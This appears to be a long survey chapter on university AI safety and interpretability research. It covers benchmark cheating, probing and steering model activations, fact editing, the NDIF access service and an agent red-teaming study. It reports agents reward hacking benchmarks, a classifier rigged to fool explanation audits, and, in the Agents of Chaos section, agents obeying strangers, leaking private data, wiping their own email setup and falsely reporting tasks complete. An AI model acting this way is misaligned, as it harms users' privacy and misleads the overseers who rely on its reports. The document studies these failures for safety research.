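Song considers cybersecurity one of the largest areas of AI risk. Defenders have to fix every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. She said AI models could find new flaws for a few dollars, while hospitals take an average of 471 days to deploy fixes. The same models can help defenders find flaws first, but a hospital remains vulnerable until it installs the fix.

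### Passing a test without doing the task

Song's group has also examined whether the tests are secure. Kang's group at Illinois had earlier used a checklist to find errors in ten agent benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* and built BenchJack, which directs coding agents to look for ways to cheat on a benchmark.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, and desktop and terminal tasks. It used the flaws to get nearly perfect scores on most of the benchmarks without completing a single task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure.

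The published scores for these benchmarks may still be accurate, because BenchJack was looking for weaknesses in the tests, while an ordinary agent is trying to complete its task. But Wang and colleagues point out that leading models sometimes reward hack without encouragement. A high score is therefore hard to interpret unless somebody has read the records of what the agent did.

On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, an extended version of BenchJack reduced the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100 per cent to below 10 per cent. In two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, it fixed every weakness it had found within three rounds. These repairs cover only the cheating methods BenchJack found, and a more capable agent might find others.

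## Reading and steering what a model represents: Harvard

The Berkeley probe for truth was hard to check, because nobody knows independently what a language model's activations stand for. At Harvard, Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas lead the Insight and Interaction Lab, which studies the inner workings of AI systems through interpretability research, data visualisation and art. The lab and its collaborators began with a network that predicts moves in a board game, where a short program can work out the right answer at every step.

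### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), including David Bau at Northeastern, trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any sign that a board existed. They wanted to know whether a network that predicts the next item in a sequence learns only surface patterns or also something about the process that produces the sequence.

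After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it had not memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out all games beginning with one particular opening move, out of four possible. That copy's first choice was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time.

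They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, compared with about 27 per cent on an untrained network, so training seemed to have added little. A slightly more complex probe, a two-layer network, was wrong on only 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network it was wrong on about 26 per cent, which suggests that the trained network had learned to represent the board, rather than the probe working it out by itself.

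The probe alone could not show that the network used this board to choose moves, so the researchers changed the board and watched the predictions. They kept the probe p fixed and adjusted the activation x until the probe reported a board B′ with one square altered:

x′ = x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. They repeated the change at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also draw on information from before the change. If the network used the board, it should now predict the moves legal on B′.

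It did so almost perfectly. The researchers counted the legal moves the predictions missed and the illegal ones they included. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left the activations alone. In another 1,000 tests, they altered the board to positions that no legal game could reach, and the average was 0.06.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probe failed because it was trained to predict each disc's colour, whereas the Othello network records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. If the network stores +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, a black disc has the value +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no fixed weight on that number can recover the colour. When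 the researchers labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with about 75 per cent for black, white and empty.

This made editing the board much simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. These edits averaged 0.10 errors, about the same as with the earlier method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors.

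The network's internal board does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are left. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network probably uses more than one method.

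*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently reports the same "mine" and "yours" code, even in a network with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found stronger evidence that they learn the layout of the board. The result has held up, but Othello is an unusually favourable case because the list of moves determines the whole board exactly, while ordinary text gives much less information about the world it describes.

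### Inference-time intervention

Kenneth Li, who had led the first Othello study, next tried a similar approach on truth. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat popular misconceptions. On these questions, a probe told true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave true answers. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had information it was not using when it wrote.

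They looked for that information in the model's attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They trained a separate probe on every head to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3 per cent of the time. The method has three steps:

1. Rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes and keep the best 48.
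2. For each of these heads, find the direction θ that runs from its average activation on false answers to its average on true ones.
3. Each time the model writes a token, replace the head's activation h with h + α·σ·θ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ, and α is the strength of the push, which the researchers set to 15. Because the addition is the same for every token, a developer can build it into the model's parameters with almost no extra computation.

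The best-known result is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. According to the paper's abstract, Alpaca's truthfulness rose from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent, but those figures are the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. The informative shares below are that product divided by the truthful share.

| Model | Combined score | Truthful answers | Informative answers | Multiple-choice accuracy |
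|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% → 74.0% | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave this answer would get a perfect truthfulness score without being useful. Stronger steering produced more of these answers, and the combined score eventually fell. At the chosen strength, Alpaca's informativeness fell by almost nothing, but Vicuna's fell by about nine percentage points.

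Examples in the prompt worked better than the intervention. When each method could use only 5 per cent of the questions, LLaMA scored 43.5 per cent with the intervention, 49.5 per cent with a few sample questions and answers in its prompt, and 51.4 per cent with both.

### What TruthfulQA measures

Li and colleagues stressed that TruthfulQA covers one part of truthfulness, the avoidance of common misconceptions. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 scored the answers, and a human check showed that they slightly overestimated truthfulness. The gains were smaller on other tests. Without further adjustment, accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on questions that people had typed into Google, and from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on trivia questions.

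The multiple-choice gains on TruthfulQA itself were only four to six points. These tests measure whether the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false ones, so the intervention seems to have changed what the models wrote much more than how they ranked the answers. High multiple-choice scores are also weak evidence of truthfulness, because Turner and Kurzeja (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a few simple rules could pick the right option about 80 per cent of the time without seeing the question. This flaw does not affect the written answers.

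### Steering in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call this kind of intervention activation steering, and several groups have compared it with simpler ways of controlling a model. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two of Google's Gemma models work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary requests. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, addressing the request and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. The researchers also tested how well each method detected a concept in a text, using the AUROC, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

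| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction learned by training | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The fourth method finds its direction the same way as inference-time intervention, which AxBench did not test. It was the best at detecting concepts but poor at steering, because a stronger push made the models stray from the request. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into many candidate concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that AxBench had underestimated sparse autoencoders. They found that with better selection and labelling of the concepts, the method came close to LoRA, which still leaves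 it well behind prompting in AxBench's original results.

In the widest comparison so far, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They tested 23 methods and measured side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No form of activation steering expressed a concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without doing more damage overall. Unlike a prompt, steering lets a developer adjust the strength continuously. Both studies used Gemma 2 models from 2024, so the results could differ on current models.

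Steering can also weaken a model's safety in ways that general knowledge tests don't detect. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that accuracy on two such tests typically changed by less than 5 per cent, while jailbreaks succeeded more often. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains why steering works for some behaviours and fails for others. A steering direction is an average over many pairs of examples. If the pairs point in different directions, the average represents none of them well and pushes some inputs the wrong way.

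### A dashboard of the model's guesses

In 2023 Viégas asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a formal work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it began addressing her as a woman. According to *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), the exchange led Viégas and Wattenberg to ask what else a chatbot guesses about its users.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a prototype that shows these guesses. They had language models write thousands of conversations while playing users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes, then trained linear probes to identify the user's group from the activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. On new conversations of the same kind, the probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

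For each characteristic, the dashboard shows the most likely group and the probe's confidence as a percentage. A user can also set a characteristic, and TalkTuner then shifts the activations in that direction and writes a new answer. A second set of probes, trained on the activations at the end of the user's last message, was slightly worse at reading the characteristics but better at steering the answers. GPT-4 matched the altered answers to the intended group 93 to 100 per cent of the time with the second set, compared with 80 to 93 per cent with the first. In AxBench, too, the best direction for reading was not the best for steering.

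Some of the changes were troubling. Asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set its representation of the user's social class to low, it answered that there were no direct flights. In the user study, the same change shortened one participant's ten-day trip to the Maldives to eight days.

In that study, 19 people asked for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used the plain chatbot, the chatbot with the dashboard, and the dashboard with controls. After six turns, the model's guesses about users' age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all turns, the guesses were more accurate for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). Three participants found that they got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Participants strongly wanted to see the model's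 guesses (6.11 out of 7), but seven worried about privacy and five found the guesses uncomfortable. Nearly all participants were students or researchers, so the results may not apply to the general public.

Even an incorrect classification could be informative. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman and that this was shaping its answers.

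### Whether companies should have to show the guesses

Wattenberg and Viégas took the prototype to a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. Weaver reports three proposals from the event: testing probes on real conversations, letting users see the traits a system infers about them, and giving companies incentives to open their models. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, has argued that the public could ask or demand that companies share what their models infer about users and let users correct mistakes. His example is a car dealer's chatbot that works out how much a customer is willing to pay.

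Workshop participants also objected that some probes may reflect stereotypes more than anything the model has learned about a person, and that a simple display can hide how complicated the system is. A dashboard could also help someone who wants to exploit users. Privacy is hard to protect, because a company that can show people its guesses about them can also store those guesses or use them to sell advertising. A disclosure rule would therefore need to limit what companies do with the guesses and include some check that the probes are accurate. The Berkman Klein Center's February 2026 notice, *Inside the Black Box*, still treats mandatory transparency as an open question.

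### Explanations that hide the reason

Another worry at the workshop was that models might start to hide their biases under scrutiny. Himabindu Lakkaraju's group at Harvard, which also worked on erase-and-check, had already helped to show that someone could build a classifier to do this. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for explaining a decision such as a refused loan. They make many altered copies of the application, see how the classifier's answers change, and estimate how much each detail mattered. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the fact that many altered copies look unlike any real application. They built a classifier e from two others:

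e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

The classifier used f, which decided by race or gender alone, for real people and ψ, which used a harmless feature, for the altered copies. The explanations from LIME and SHAP were based mostly on ψ's outputs, so they often pointed to the harmless feature while the classifier discriminated in every decision about a real applicant. An auditor who relied on either method could have approved the classifier.

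Explanations can also mislead when nobody has rigged the classifier. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), also in Lakkaraju's group, compared six explanation methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. One of their measures is the share of the most important features that two methods have in common. If each method lists five features and two appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.4. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists the researchers consulted had no established way to decide which to believe.

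Finale Doshi-Velez, also at Harvard, and Been Kim at Google had called for stricter standards in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers often claimed a model was interpretable because it looked that way to them, and proposed three levels of testing. The most demanding has real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The next has ordinary people do simplified tasks. The least demanding involves no people and measures a substitute for interpretability, such as the size of a decision tree, which makes sense only if earlier tests with people have shown that the substitute matters.

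TalkTuner's study roughly meets the second level, because real people used the tool on tasks the researchers set. Inference-time intervention meets none of the levels as an explanation, since nobody tested whether its directions help people understand a model. But both it and the Othello experiments tested the effect of changing activations, which is a stronger check than comparing explanations with one another.

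### Boaz Barak's safety course

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist known for his work in cryptography and complexity theory, also works on safety at OpenAI. He co-wrote *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), which describes how OpenAI trains models on the text of its safety rules and teaches them to reason about those rules before answering. At Harvard he teaches a seminar on AI safety, and students publish accounts of the classes online.

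Barak taught AI safety as a branch of security in the class that Cakar, one of the students, wrote up. His example was MD5, a function that produces a short fingerprint of a file. In 1993, two years after MD5 was designed, researchers found a weakness in one of its components, and many people dismissed the early attacks as academic. By 2012, malware called Flame was using the flaw to forge a Microsoft certificate. Barak concluded that a successful attack shows only the minimum that attackers can do, and that designers have to build security in from the start. He worried that prompt injection would be "the buffer overflow of the 2020's". Buffer overflows are software flaws that programmers spent decades patching before they adopted languages that prevent them.

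A student asked Nicholas Carlini, a guest lecturer, whether his team had tried to interpret the tokens in the jailbreak suffixes their search found. He said they had, but that it was easy to justify almost any interpretation afterwards and very hard to find one that an experiment could refute. Barak made a similar point about another of Carlini's attacks, warning that researchers can easily invent a story that makes them believe they understand a model.

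## Shared access to the inside of large models: Northeastern

David Bau at Northeastern University co-wrote the Othello study, in which researchers edited a network's internal representation of the game board. He and his colleagues have also edited facts in a model trained on ordinary text. Such experiments require access to a model's activations and parameters. Few academics have that access for the largest models, so Bau's group now runs a national service that provides it.

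### Finding a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) asked where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Kevin Meng was then at MIT. The team worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each of its layers combines attention with a small network called an MLP, which processes one token at a time.

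Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on the same text:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and one token, and let the model finish.

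They then calculate

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

If the noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 60 to 10 per cent and restoring one activation raises it to 40, that activation's effect is 30 percentage points.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects just before the answer, but the effect at the subject's name was a new finding. Most of it came from the MLPs. Restoring only an MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

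The researchers concluded that as soon as the model has read a subject's name, MLPs in the middle layers recall what it has learned about that subject. Attention in later layers then carries that information to the end of the sentence, where the model uses it.

### Editing a fact

To test this account, the team tried to change a fact by altering one MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a matrix W inside the MLP as a memory. The matrix turns a key k, the numbers that identify the subject, into a value v, the numbers that stand for what the model recalls about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

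1. Find the key k* by averaging the relevant activation over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle".
2. Search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*) · (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C describes how keys usually overlap, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, so the new fact is in place. The value for any other key k shifts in the same direction, by a fraction r = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*) of the full change. If another Seattle landmark has an r of 0.05, its value shifts by 5 per cent of that change. The formula keeps this interference as small as possible across the sampled keys.

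On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the model edited with ROME gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved 99.6 per cent. The researchers therefore built a harder test from false statements that would not have appeared in the model's training data. A good edit has to hold when the prompt is reworded, without changing what the model says about other subjects. Meng and colleagues reported that ROME did both, while each of the other methods they tried did one at the expense of the other.

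### Why an edit doesn't show where a fact was

Many interpretability researchers test a claim about where a behaviour is located in a model by editing that location and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the evidence for a location is stronger, whether the behaviour could be changed without editing that location, or whether editing another location would have worked better. The paper reports that the layers causal tracing picks out are not reliably the best ones to edit.

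An edit to one layer can override something that the model recalled in another. Meng and colleagues had themselves guessed that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit to one of them doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

Causal tracing still shows which activations matter when an unaltered model answers a question, but it is a poor guide to where a change will lastingly remove dangerous knowledge from the model.

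### The models researchers study

GPT-2 XL was small even in 2022. GPT-3, released two years earlier, had more than a hundred times as many parameters. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus, Bau and colleagues (2024) measured how often interpretability research used small models. They started with the 411 works cited in a survey of the field and kept the 184 that reported experiments on open-weight language models of the standard design. For each paper, they found the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

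Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied only models that scored below 40 per cent, although much better open-weight models were available. In 2019 and 2020, the typical newly released open-weight model was 2.7 times as large as the typical model that researchers studied. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The figures are approximate, because the papers all came from one survey's references and the team had to estimate the scores of some older models from their size. Some researchers also choose small models because they are easier to understand. But cost and engineering clearly matter. Parameters usually take two bytes each, so the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, needs about 810 gigabytes of memory. That is more than ten of the 80-gigabyte processors common in AI research can hold, and researchers who have enough processors still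 have to split the model across them and adapt their experiments.

### Sending an experiment to the model

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric, or NDIF. Inference means running a trained model. NDIF keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared computers at the University of Illinois, and researchers elsewhere send in experiments to run on the models.

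Researchers write the experiments with NNsight, the group's free extension of PyTorch, a standard programming tool in AI. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate it with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the prompt "The truth is the". The experiment works like this:

1. The researcher chooses three neurons, which are single numbers inside an MLP, in one of the middle layers. One line of code sets all three to 10 at the last token of the prompt, and another asks for the model's output.
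2. NNsight does not run these lines yet. It turns them into an intervention graph, a record of each operation and the point where it connects to the model's own computation.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
4. NDIF runs the model up to the chosen layer, sets the three neurons to 10, and lets the remaining layers work from the altered numbers.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher asked to save. In this case they show that the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

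The example shows how to use the software. It is not evidence that these neurons represent truth, because it relies on one prompt and such a strong intervention.

An intervention graph connects to the model in two ways. A getter copies a value out of the model's run so that the researcher's code can use it, and a setter puts a value back in. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment cannot use the result of a late layer to change an earlier layer in the same run.

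A researcher can use one getter and one setter to copy an activation from one sentence to another, much as causal tracing copies one between two runs of the same sentence. In another of the paper's examples, the model processes "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and the same sentence about the Louvre. The code copies the early-layer activation at the end of "Colosseum" into the matching position in the Louvre sentence. The model then outputs "Rome" for the Louvre instead of "Paris".

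The graph also lets many people safely share one model. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon let researchers attach any code to a model, so each researcher needed a separate copy. NDIF applies a researcher's changes for one experiment only and leaves the shared parameters unchanged. Users can run only the models that the developer has allowed them to access.

### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a university computing node that had four Nvidia H100 processors and was reserved for one researcher. They timed loading each model and running one experiment that moved activations between prompts, using 32 examples.

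| Model | Where it ran | Loading the model | Running the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Own node | 6.0 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | NDIF | 0.5 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | Own node | 43.6 seconds | 2.0 seconds |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | NDIF | 0.7 seconds | 2.4 seconds |

NDIF saves time because the model is already loaded. Each experiment takes a little longer than on the researcher's own node because the request and results travel over a network. This extra time would cancel out the saving after about 114 runs with the larger model and about eight with the smaller one. A researcher who already has a powerful node and plans thousands of runs would therefore finish sooner on that node. NDIF mainly benefits researchers without such a node.

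The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The two ran an unaltered model at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster for experiments that changed activations, because Petals has to send the activations to the researcher's computer, which changes them and sends them back.

The transfer time adds up quickly. If a researcher has 32 prompts of 20 tokens and the model has 4,096 two-byte activations per token in each layer, one layer's activations come to about 5 megabytes. The test network carried about 60 megabytes a second, so sending them out and back takes nearly 0.2 seconds. Changing all 32 layers of a model would take more than five seconds in transfers alone.

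NDIF handled requests one after another, so it slowed down when many people used it at once. When the team simulated up to 100 people sending requests to the smaller Llama model, the typical wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. The researchers planned to combine requests from several users into a single run.

### NDIF in 2026

NDIF is free to use. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own hardware, but the NSF-funded computers are for research and teaching by people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A web application called Workbench lets people run experiments without writing code.

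In spring 2026 NDIF advertised access to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and claimed users at more than 100 universities and laboratories. According to an unofficial copy of its front page from June, more than 110 published papers had used NDIF or NNsight, and the hardware consisted of one machine with eight Nvidia H200 processors and six machines with four older A40s each.

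That is a modest amount of equipment for a national service. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 gigabytes of memory and fits on one of the smaller machines, which have 192. The 405-billion-parameter Llama would take up most of the H200 machine's roughly 1,130 gigabytes. The June page labels the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llamas "hot" and the 405-billion-parameter Llama and DeepSeek-R1 "warm", which suggests that the two largest models do not stay loaded all the time. If so, the first person to use one of them would have to wait for it to load, and NDIF's advantage is in loading time.

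NDIF has narrowed but not closed the gap its founders measured, since Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. The $9 million grant remains its main known source of funding. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026) lists NDIF among the projects that use the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a programme through which government agencies and companies give researchers computing time and other help.

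NDIF depends on models that other organisations choose to release, and most developers publish the parameters but not the training data. A researcher can use NDIF to see which activations matter when Llama recalls a fact, but cannot check what the training data said about it. In a separate project, NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia are funding the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, to build fully open models, with public training data and code as well as parameters.

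### Bau's case for inside access

Bau sees NDIF as both a tool for academics and a model for how society could oversee AI companies. In the memo *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) criticises both of the usual ways of releasing a model. If a company keeps its model closed, outsiders cannot study its inner workings, and knowledge about the most powerful systems stays with a few firms. This leaves society badly prepared for problems that those firms did not foresee.

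A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot take them back. Bau's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people have used to make sexual images of children. So many copies exist that the company behind it has no practical way to stop this.

He proposes a middle way, in which researchers can read and change a model's activations while the parameters stay with a host. The host could be a neutral organisation instead of the company that developed the model. This would also suit businesses that adapt a model with their own data and do not want to show that data to a developer who may compete with them. Because the host keeps the only copy, it can update the model for everyone when someone discovers a danger.

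Bau argues that most safety testing looks for problems people have already thought of. He wants many independent scientists to be able to investigate a model at any time, so that someone is in a position to explain a new problem when it appears.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024), which Bau co-wrote, argues that the auditors whom governments may ask to check AI systems also need access to the inside of models. An auditor who can only send prompts and read answers cannot use gradients to search for attacks, examine activations, or fine-tune the model to see what it can do without its refusals.

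Princeton's fine-tuning experiments support this. One model refused most harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. An auditor who could only prompt the model would have to guess the phrase. Access to the model's internals would give the auditor more ways to look but wouldn't guarantee success, because interpretability methods often produce explanations that nobody can confirm.

### The misuse objection

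Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their tools could help someone exploit a model's weaknesses, and they urge responsible use and monitoring. The added risk is small for the models NDIF hosts now, because anyone can already download them and the Princeton work showed how easily fine-tuning removes their refusals.

Shared access is harder to arrange for closed models, because a company's first fear is that someone will copy the parameters through the service. Bau answers that a host can forbid this by contract and also limit how much data leaves its computers. If all users together could download only 5 gigabytes a day, copying a model the size of the largest Llama would take more than five months, and the host could notice long before then. Researchers could still work within this limit, because an experiment usually needs to return only a few numbers.

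A download limit does not prevent harmful answers, however, because instructions for a weapon take up only a few kilobytes. NNsight also lets researchers fine-tune a model remotely, so a user could remove a closed model's refusals for the length of an experiment and ask it anything. The host would have to check who its users are, keep records and monitor what they ask. It would still have more control than a developer has over a downloaded model, because it can close accounts. These risks make access for a small number of vetted auditors much easier to justify than access for everyone.

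This is still a proposal for closed models. The NNsight paper encourages companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to adopt the system, and says they could do so without giving up their secrets. All the models that NDIF advertised in 2026 were open-weight.

### Agents of Chaos

Bau's group has also studied failures that appear only when a model acts in the world. For *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, in a team led from Northeastern, set up six AI agents and invited researchers to try to break them. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, stored memory and messaging services. Four agents, including Ash, Flux and Jarvis, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and the other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

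Each agent had its own virtual computer and could run any command on it. The agents could send email, talk to people and to one another on the chat service Discord, and rewrite their own instructions. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and was supposed to be in charge of it. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks, and many of them talked to agents they did not own.

In the first case study, a researcher emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret from its owner. Ash mentioned that the secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email. It had no tool for deleting a single message. When she pressed it, Ash suggested resetting the whole email account, checked that she agreed, and wiped its own email setup. Ash reported that the reset was complete, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the email software.

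Other researchers got agents to obey people who had no authority over them. The agents Doug and Mira listed, moved and disclosed files for a stranger, although they refused to show her their own configuration files. One researcher accused another agent, Ash, of breaching his privacy, said he was short of time, and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash sent him the details of 124 messages, most of them unrelated to him, and later the full text of nine.

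The test of Jarvis shows how much a refusal can depend on wording. The team put an invented person's Social Security number, bank details and medical information into the mailbox that Jarvis managed. Jarvis refused when a researcher who was not its owner asked for the number directly, but when he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with every detail visible.

The team also tried to make agents waste computing power. A researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and they did so for about an hour before stopping on their own. In a simpler test, someone asked Ash to watch a file for changes. Ash started two programs that would have run forever and reported that the setup was complete.

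This experiment began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut one down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

### What case studies can establish

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example, and did not try to measure how often agents fail. An agent that leaks emails once in two attempts can produce the same case study as one that leaks them once in a thousand. The paper reports eleven cases in its abstract and ten in its introduction to the cases. The numbering runs to 16 because it includes some attacks that the agents resisted.

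The set-up made failures more likely. OpenClaw's developers warn against letting untrusted people talk to an agent, and the team deliberately ignored this warning. The team also gave the agents unrestricted control of their computers, which is not the default. People started most of the agents' actions, so the study provides little evidence about what agents do when left alone. It also can't show whether Claude or Kimi is safer, because different people tried different things on each.

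Gray Swan, by contrast, counted every attempt in its contests and scored each one against a chosen target, so its results can be used to estimate failure rates. But a contest finds only the failures its organisers thought to list, and they would be unlikely to list an agent destroying its own email software to protect a stranger's secret. The Northeastern agents also ran for days with real mail accounts and lasting memory, so one mistake could affect what happened later.

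The false reports may be the most useful finding for people who run agents. Ash reported that it had completed the reset that was supposed to remove the password, and a supervisor who read only its messages would have believed the email was gone. The owner found that it was still there by checking the mailbox, much as the Illinois hacking benchmark checks a website's state instead of asking the agent whether it succeeded.

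Explaining why an agent behaves like this would require looking inside its model. Only Anthropic can do that for Doug and Mira. Ash runs on Kimi K2.5, which is open to anyone but has about a trillion parameters, more than any model NDIF advertises.

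## How the groups came to call their work AI safety

In 2016, few researchers who attacked image classifiers or tried to explain them would have said they worked on AI safety. They published on security, robustness or interpretability, and AI safety was a small field with its own questions. The way they described their work changed over about seven years, and most of the stages appear in research agendas and funding calls.

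### Accidents and attackers

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined its subject as accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It listed five problems, none involving an attacker, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker, or disable its own vision so that it can't find any mess. The other three problems were supervising the robot when people can't check it often, letting it experiment safely, and keeping it reliable in places unlike those where it trained.

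Near the end, the team listed related problems that it supported work on but did not examine. These included security ("What can a malicious adversary do to a ML system?") and transparency, the question of how people can understand complicated systems. Most of the university groups came from one of these two subjects. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* instead describes AI safety as the study of long-term risks from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's.

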